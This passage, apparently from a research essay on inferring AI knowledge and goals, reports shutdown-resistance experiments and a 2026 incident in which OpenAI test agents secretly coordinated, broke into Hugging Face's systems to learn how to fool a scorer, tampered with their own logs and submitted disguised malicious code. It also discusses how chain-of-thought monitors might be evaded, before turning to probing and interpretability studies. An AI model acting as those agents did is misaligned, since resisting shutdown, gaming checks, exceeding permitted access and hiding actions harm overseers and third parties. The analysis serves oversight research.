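The clarified prompt therefore rules out the first explanation for Gemini in this setting, but an experimenter would have to remove the task to distinguish between the other two.

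Palisade's own results suggest that confusion over which instruction has priority does not explain all of the resistance. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tested increasingly explicit prompts, the last of which said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. In the larger study, models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. One would expect the opposite if models were only trying to work out which instruction had more authority.

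### The Hugging Face investigation

Researchers in those experiments could change a sentence and run the model again, but investigators of a real incident usually have only the records it left. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. They came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

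The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must obtain a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents did not need anyone else's answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any of their tasks. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for not using the specified weakness. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to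 learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the data. An observer who credited them only with the goal of passing would have predicted that they would hand in the data and stop. Adding their false belief about the check explains why they went on for days.

Even then, some behaviour doesn't fit the goal of passing. Several agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help peers. But one researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. The investigation did not cover how training had shaped the agents.

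The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts captured just over 90% of the relevant message activity. Agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases found were small, obvious trials, but subtler alterations could have been missed.

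The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, and that uncertainty extends to their statement of the motive, which uses the word "seemed".

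OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This compares the agents' actions with what OpenAI wanted, whereas Wijk and colleagues describe what the agents were trying to achieve. The two descriptions are compatible. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, and calls it a failure of alignment as much as of security. If so, the agents' habit of contacting one another came before these tasks, and a false belief about ExploitGym's scorer can't explain how it began.

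Agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation because they are not independent. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI supplied and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of the case for the motive rests on what the agents wrote before they acted, and there are some reasons to take that writing seriously. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so training should have put little pressure on the agents to make their reasoning look innocent. The agents discussed cheating openly even while they looked for ways to disguise their actions, and they appeared not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about altering records always named the automated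 scorer as the target, never a human reader.

Observers could also sometimes predict an agent's next action from its reasoning. One agent had prepared an experiment that would have helped the others learn more about the scorer. It wrote that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own task and would bring little benefit, and it removed the experiment minutes before finishing. An observer could have expected this from the agent's reasoning, but not from the agents' general helpfulness.

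But a chain of thought can leave out or misdescribe what produced an action, and these were so terse and full of private names that they were hard to read even when accurate. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages verbatim. The summaries could also mislead. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model that summarised the episode for the investigators did not make the deception clear.

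Agents in the same position also reasoned their way to different actions. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful to the group. Another agent, in a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the activity malicious and took no part. Such passages can show which considerations an agent took into account, but it is harder to tell from them which one determined its action.

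Rajamanoharan and Nanda used written reasoning more safely, taking their hypothesis from what Gemini wrote and then testing it with a new prompt that clarified the order of priority. If Gemini had still resisted, they would have had to give up the explanation, however sincere the reasoning sounded.

In its technical report, OpenAI says it intends to monitor chains of thought more widely. Such a monitor can catch a plan only if the agent writes it down. If developers later penalise agents for the plans that monitors find, the agents may learn to keep making such plans without writing them down.

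### Outside the conditions that someone has tested

An experimenter could test the predictions of Wijk and colleagues' explanation. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because they believed there was a strict scorer, similar agents who learn that no one will read their transcripts should hand in the data and stop. If the agents were mainly following requests from other agents, similar agents should keep helping even after they have passed. The existing records aren't enough to distinguish between such possibilities, because every agent worked under much the same conditions. For example, one of the main coordinators appeared to lose interest in the attack after a search turned up nothing useful, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of its allotted compute.

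Behavioural evidence best supports predictions about situations like those already observed. A developer has good reason to expect Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow a shutdown in Palisade's environment if the prompt gives the shutdown priority. The developer has much less reason to expect the same of a model that has been working for days towards a goal it acquired in training, because the study did not vary how long the model worked or where its goal came from.

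More tests of the same kind may not show which goals a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems grow more capable, since a system with other goals may behave well because this is useful to it, for instance to avoid being modified. If such a system recognises the tests as tests, even a thousand of them will give the same results as they would for a system that shares its developers' aims. To tell the two systems apart, an experimenter has to think of a situation in which they would act differently and be able to stage it safely.

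METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Both questions were outside the scope of the six-day investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

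## Experiments that look for knowledge in a network's activations

Two networks can behave alike in every test anyone has thought of and still rely on different information. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by looking at their activations. The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from the activations.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers that a film review is favourable. They run the model on thousands of reviews, record the activations at one layer, and label each review by hand. Then they train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

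P(favourable) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's own weights. Researchers then test the probe on reviews that weren't used to train it.

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the network learned. One control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, where its accuracy can't come from anything the network learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed another control, which uses arbitrary labels that a probe can only learn by memorising.

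Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information. In Newell's terms, a representation is knowledge plus access, and a probe supplies its own access. A written list of chess moves contains the position on the board, but a reader has to replay the game to find it, and a powerful enough probe could do the replaying itself. A linear probe does little more than compute weighted sums. If it succeeds, the network's next layer could easily use the information too, because that layer also begins with weighted sums. To find out whether the network does use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

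### A network trained on Othello moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports both steps, using a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a list of moves does not include its current colour.

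Li and colleagues trained the network only on such lists, from 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Its top choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any of the games that began with it. That network's error rate on the full test set was only 0.02%.

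The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so an observer could already credit the network with knowing the board. But it might instead have learned a long list of correlations between moves. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same probe on the untrained network stayed at about 26%. The activations therefore contained the state of the board, though apparently in a form that linear probes could not read accurately.

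Li and colleagues next tested whether the network used the board information the probe had found. They picked a square, changed the activations until the probe's output for that square switched to a different colour, and let the network continue. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, because the layer after the first edit tended to restore the original colour from information they had not edited. In 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves on average. If the edit had had no effect, the figure would have been 2.68.

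In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that legal play can never produce, and the average was 0.06 against 2.59. A list of correlations between moves can't easily explain this result, because no legal sequence of moves leads to those boards. The claim that the network knows the board now met the standard Newell found in programmers' talk, which requires that a structure hold the information and help select the action.

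### A simpler code for the same board

The extra processing turned out to be unnecessary. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas linear probes for black and white had reached only about 75%. The network's code for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a single weighted sum can't do.

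Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the activations. They changed a disc's owner by adding one fixed list of numbers at each layer, and got an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit. The claim that the network represents the board also became stronger, because the network needs little processing to reach the information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) have since reported, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, that seven other language models trained on the game all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

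The episode also shows how much a probe's result depends on what researchers decide to look for. Black and white are the obvious categories for a person watching a game of Othello, but they were the wrong pair to probe for. The probe gave a misleading answer about the form of the knowledge, and it might as easily have missed the knowledge altogether. Daniel Filan, in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, raised the same worry about an early method that found a direction for stripes in an image network by comparing pictures with and without stripes. The method assumed the network would have a concept of stripes because people do.

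The board representation also does not fully explain how the network finds legal moves. From about halfway through the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board representation late in the game still changes the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses the board for some of them. This may help reconcile the probe results with Vafa and colleagues' finding that a retrained Othello network often reconstructs a wrong board that allows the right moves. The activations can distinguish two boards even if a retrained copy relies mainly on the differences that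 affect which moves are legal.

### A board computed by local rules

None of this shows how the network works out the board from the moves. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found no single procedure. Their best guess is that the network combines many rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is wrong when the disc on B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the mistake.

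The network's design makes it difficult to use the tidier method a person would use, which is to update the board after each move. To decide which discs flip now, the network would need the finished board from the previous move, but that is only ready in a late layer, and information can't travel back to an earlier one. In discussion of the post, one reader tried to think of a neater algorithm that a network of this shape could run and couldn't come up with much. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that such an algorithm exists alongside the rules.

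The step from board to legal moves looks similar. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a particular move legal. For 75.2% of them, at least one unit in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly detects a small group of patterns that includes the one in question. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a short decision tree to each unit, much like the trees that ID3 builds. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 well. The rest may take part in computations that no short rule describes.

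They then switched off the units for one pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of positions. The units behave as their trees describe, but the network usually has another way to reach the move. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence against the idea that single units carry out readable rules, though only for one specific set of rules.

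These findings count against the claim that the network knows the rule of Othello the way a player does, but not against the claim that it knows the board. Ned Block's conversation machine failed a similar test, because an engineer could change one of its answers about Paris without changing the others. The Othello network passes the test for its knowledge of the board, because changing one disc changes every move that depends on it. For the rule, it looks more like Block's machine. A player who forgot that diagonal lines count would make mistakes all over the board, but researchers can damage the network's handling of one diagonal at one square and leave most of the others working.

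An observer who knows only that the network represents the board correctly would also not know when to expect its rare illegal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest looking for them in unusual positions that the local rules handle badly.

### Probes for truth and belief

In Othello, researchers could compute the correct board for every example. Checking is harder when a model has information that its overseers lack. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the system's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

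One could train a second model, a reporter, to read the activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand. A reporter that says what the system knows would match all of those answers, but so would one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The second reporter will say that the diamond is safe when the thief has fooled the camera. The training data can't separate the two reporters, just as an observer could not tell from two examples which tree ID3 would build.

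Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human answers altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question and attaches "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other. A probe reads the activations for each copy and gives probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises a probe that assigns every answer a probability of 50%. The probe was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, averaged over six models and ten sets of questions.

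A probe that gets everything backwards scores just as well on this measure, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means true. The same symmetry let Armstrong and Mindermann swap an agent's goals for their opposites. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann pointed out that "most people believe this" flips between "yes" and "no" in much the same way as truth, so a consistent probe could be tracking that instead. They also tested probes that other researchers had trained with labels. These did well on ordinary statements but often failed on negated ones.

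Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) supported the first objection by proving that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy Burns's condition perfectly. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, the method could find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

Probes trained with labels have improved since. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) traced the trouble with negated statements to a second direction in the activations, which responds to truth in opposite ways for plain and negated statements. They got better results by training on both kinds of statement. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on cases in which Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their tests, but they still judged it inadequate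 as a defence against deception.

Such scores depend on correct labels for the deceptive replies, and Smith and colleagues' experiments with Gemini show how hard it is to tell whether a model believes what it says. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a linear probe may recover information the model never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for belief. The best truth probes do well on accuracy, but the other three standards need separate tests.

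### Finding a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, the method used in the Eiffel Tower edit, seemed to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers scramble the model's input so that it no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Paris", the fact seems to be stored there, and that layer should be the place to edit the weights.

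In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared where tracing located each of many facts with how well an edit at each layer worked. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, whatever the fact, and once the layer was known, the tracing result hardly improved predictions of an edit's success. Editing a layer that tracing had not picked out could often change the fact.

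An edit can work by overriding a fact downstream of where the model stores it. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that point can alter the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. This is less of a problem for the Othello edits, because they support a claim about what the activations represent, not where the network stores information. They also had to produce the full set of legal moves on a new board, which would be hard to do by overriding a single answer.

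### Everything the best Go program knows

Board positions and the location of a tower are easy to put into words, but much of what a strong game-playing program has learned may not be. In 2021, Filan challenged researchers to know everything the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without playing it out, and write a new program that played the same way without copying the network's numbers.

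One reader objected that the goal looked unmanageable for some senses of "know", because an athlete knows how to run or catch, and nobody could turn those instincts into a set of statements. Filan replied that the statements should cover the instincts, but could take the form of advice about what to do in which case. He guessed that the job would take at least ten person-years. The reader answered that Filan was in effect asking for a revival of old-fashioned AI, in which programmers tried to write down an expert's knowledge as rules.

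The reply makes the challenge coherent, but a complete list of what to do in each case is Newell's infinite table, and the finite list that stands in for it may be as long as the network. In the Othello results, the network uses thousands of units for a game whose rules fit in a paragraph, and short decision trees describe fewer than half of the units in one layer.

It is also unclear at what point to ask what a program knows. The best Go program might be one that trains itself for a million years before its first move. It would know almost nothing at the start, but Dietterich's definition allows unlimited time, so by that definition it would already know everything it was going to learn. Filan suggested asking what the program knows at each point in its computation. The reader preferred to say that someone knows a thing if they can fairly easily extract it from a model they have in mind.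 This makes access part of the definition of knowledge, whereas Newell had excluded it.

Nobody has met the challenge. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022) showed how far off success was by training an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games, using a strategy that a decent amateur could easily beat. People had studied KataGo's play for years without noticing this weakness.

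### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Lisa Schut and colleagues attempted a smaller version of the task with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) looks for concepts that the program has and human players lack. AlphaZero evaluates several continuations before it moves. As candidate concepts, the researchers took directions along which its activations scored higher throughout the continuation it chose than throughout a worse one it rejected.

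The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it passed two tests. It had to be teachable, meaning an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved at finding the right moves after training on positions that illustrate the concept. It also had to be new, meaning it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations in similar positions, and tried a fresh set. All four did better on the second set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The sample is small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

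The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without being given a statement of them, as one athlete might learn from watching another. This somewhat weakens the athlete objection, since people can apparently acquire such knowledge without anyone putting it into sentences. But it doesn't give Filan what he asked for, because a grandmaster who has learned to use a concept may still be unable to say what it is. The method also filters out concepts that are too hard to teach.

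### Representations that a model can put into words

Language models might seem to be easier, because they can describe what they know. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activity that it is able to describe, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word-sized unit in the model's vocabulary, their method finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either at once or later on. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses:

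*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ stands for the activations at layer *l*, and *h*_final for the last layer's activations at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in *h*ₗ would alter *h*_final. Averaging over a thousand varied texts is important because it isolates what the model could say in many situations from the peculiarities of any one. Multiplying the current activations by *J*ₗ and then by the model's own output weights gives a ranked list of words.

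These words need not appear in the prompt or the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, swaps of this kind produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

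They also tested whether different parts of the model read the same representation. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Block's machine lacked this behaviour. The exchange was less reliable across the full set of 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, working in 76 of them, or 101 at double strength. It failed most often with numbers, and generally where the original concept was only faintly present.

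One experiment bears directly on what the model knows. The model reads a passage in Spanish, and the researchers exchange "Spanish" for "French" while it reads the question that follows:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
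| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | yes | yes |

The pattern held across eight passages, and something similar happened with line lengths. The model can break lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the break. When the model is asked how long the line is, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65.

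An observer would explain all four normal results in the table by saying that the model knows the passage is in Spanish. After the exchange, no single belief about the language fits the results, because the model reports French while it writes Spanish. The model evidently has at least two routes to the information, one for reports and reasoning that a question calls for and another for routine work such as continuing a text. Newell's slogan allows for this, since the same knowledge can be accessed in several ways, but a description at the knowledge level would not show that the routes could give different results.

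The lens covers the first route. It describes at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer, but that part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part readable with the lens, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. When they completely suppressed the strongest readable directions, the model could still judge grammar and pick out answers from a passage, but its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

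A developer who watches the lens may therefore see a plan that the model is working out but miss a habit that training has made routine. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that the lens would show every sophisticated plan. The lens is also blank or unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and it has no single entry for an idea that takes more than one vocabulary item, such as "prompt injection".

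Its output is a list of words, so Chalmers's objection to lists of concepts applies. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has combined them, and the same words could accompany a belief, a guess or a question. Swapping "spider" for "ant" partly fills this gap by showing what the model does with the concept. A log of the model's beliefs would need that kind of evidence for every entry.

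## Experiments that recover the mechanism behind a known ability

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a language model shows that the concept affects the model's answer about the number of legs, but not how the model gets from the animal to the number. Researchers can trace this kind of mechanism most easily when nobody disputes what the network knows. If a network answers every addition problem correctly, an observer can say that it knows addition and predict all its answers from that. Recovering the mechanism is then worthwhile only if it tells the observer something besides what the network will answer.

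### Addition on a circle

Several teams have studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 5 is 3, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design that language models use, on sums of this kind with 113 in place of 12. There are 12,769 possible problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It first memorised those answers and failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the others right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

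Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network holds the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of their sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
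3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It does this on five circles with different frequencies, adds the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

Take 75 + 60, which is 135, or 22 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out full turns, 75 sits at 105 degrees and 60 at 156. Their sum is 261 degrees, which is where 22 sits. But this circle can hardly tell 22 from 30, because eight more steps of 44.6 degrees come within about three degrees of a full turn. The other four circles separate them. If all five count equally, the scores are:

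| Frequency | Score for 22 | Score for 23 | Score for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the real network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, which was mostly noise, the loss fell by 70%.

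The description "It knows addition modulo 113" predicts the finished network's answers as well as the mechanism does, and in fewer words. The mechanism is more useful for following the network's training. The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, while answers to new problems stayed poor. Accuracy on new problems jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. An observer who saw only the answers would have noticed no progress for thousands of passes. But even knowing the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

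### A second way to add on a circle

A slightly different network may add by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the step in which a transformer sets how much information to take from each part of its input, while the other had a fixed version that weighted every part equally. Ordinary attention lets a network multiply one input by another, as the rotation method requires. Zhong and colleagues call that method the Clock and concluded that the network with fixed attention used a different one, the Pizza.

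The Pizza method averages the two positions and determines the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2. But 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, so the method has to give the same answer for opposite slices.

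The Pizza method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. On any one circle, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is 1 when the two numbers are equal and about 0.03 when they are as close to opposite as possible. The network compensates by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually closer together on another.

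When Zhong and colleagues cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles it scored 91.4%. The ordinary network still scored 100% after a comparable cut. The description "it knows addition" fits both intact networks, but predicting which sums will go wrong after damage requires knowing the mechanism.

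Later work disputes whether there are two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the main layer formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock could work in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract procedure for all such networks, an approximation to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, you can identify a whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each circle rules out some answers, and together the circles leave one.

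*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which measures how little the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. Their Clock network had scored 0.85 and their Pizza network 0.17. The networks in the newer paper, which add modulo 31, score between 0.976 and 0.990, so by this test they are Clocks. The paper also warns against choosing a mechanism by how well its formula fits, since the Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in an artificial Pizza, and vice versa.

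These findings can all be true because they concern different stages of the computation. Two networks may receive the same disc of midpoints and process it differently afterwards. Whether we count this as one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

### Two accounts of combining shuffles

Five cards can be arranged in 120 orders, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle. Combining two shuffles into one is an example of a group operation, and so is adding hours on a clock. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to find the combined shuffle. Both teams' networks answered almost perfectly, but the teams described different mechanisms.

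Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation method. One can represent every shuffle by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. For a clock, these matrices are rotations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by

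tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here ρ turns a shuffle into its matrix, *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when *c* has the same effect as the other two shuffles combined. Scores computed this way from two of the possible sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's own scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which concerns only whether a shuffle is odd or even. Instead, they found units that each test for one thing, such as whether the top card ends up at the bottom. In a simplified version of such a unit, positions one to five have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the first shuffle moves the top card to position two, it contributes 2. If the second shuffle moves the card in position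 two to the bottom, it contributes −2. The total is 0 only when the two positions match, which is exactly when the top card ends up at the bottom. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of card and final position, are enough to identify the shuffle.

The units in these networks output zero whenever their total is negative, so half of the mismatches look like matches, and the network needs extra units to tell them apart. Stander and colleagues' account therefore predicts that the network should do better if the units output the absolute value of the total instead. When they made that change without retraining, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². The matrix account does not predict this improvement. They also argued that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits both accounts.

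Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then weakened the support from these interventions by repeating them on a network that they knew the card-position account could not describe. The results went in the same direction. They concluded that both teams had described individual units correctly but neither had fully explained how the units combine to give the answer. In their account, the matrices move a small set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners, and the network has a unit for each pair of points. This explains why the units look like pieces of matrices to one team and like card positions to the other.

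Three teams took about two years to reach the current account of how a tiny network performs a task that mathematicians understand completely, although they agreed throughout on what the network could do.

### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the parts it uses for arithmetic also do many other jobs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in several models, mainly Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with those from other problems to see which parts affected its answers. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

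Within those parts, Nikankin and colleagues found many units that each follow a narrow rule. One unit becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every answer in that range. Others become active when, for example, the first number is even. Each rule that applies to 226 − 68 adds a little to the score for 158, until that score is the highest. Of the 3,200 most important units for each operation, 91% fitted some rule of this kind. They call the collection a bag of heuristics, and place it between a general algorithm and a memorised table.

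Researchers tested the rules by switching off all the units associated with one rule. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall further because several other rules still supported each answer.

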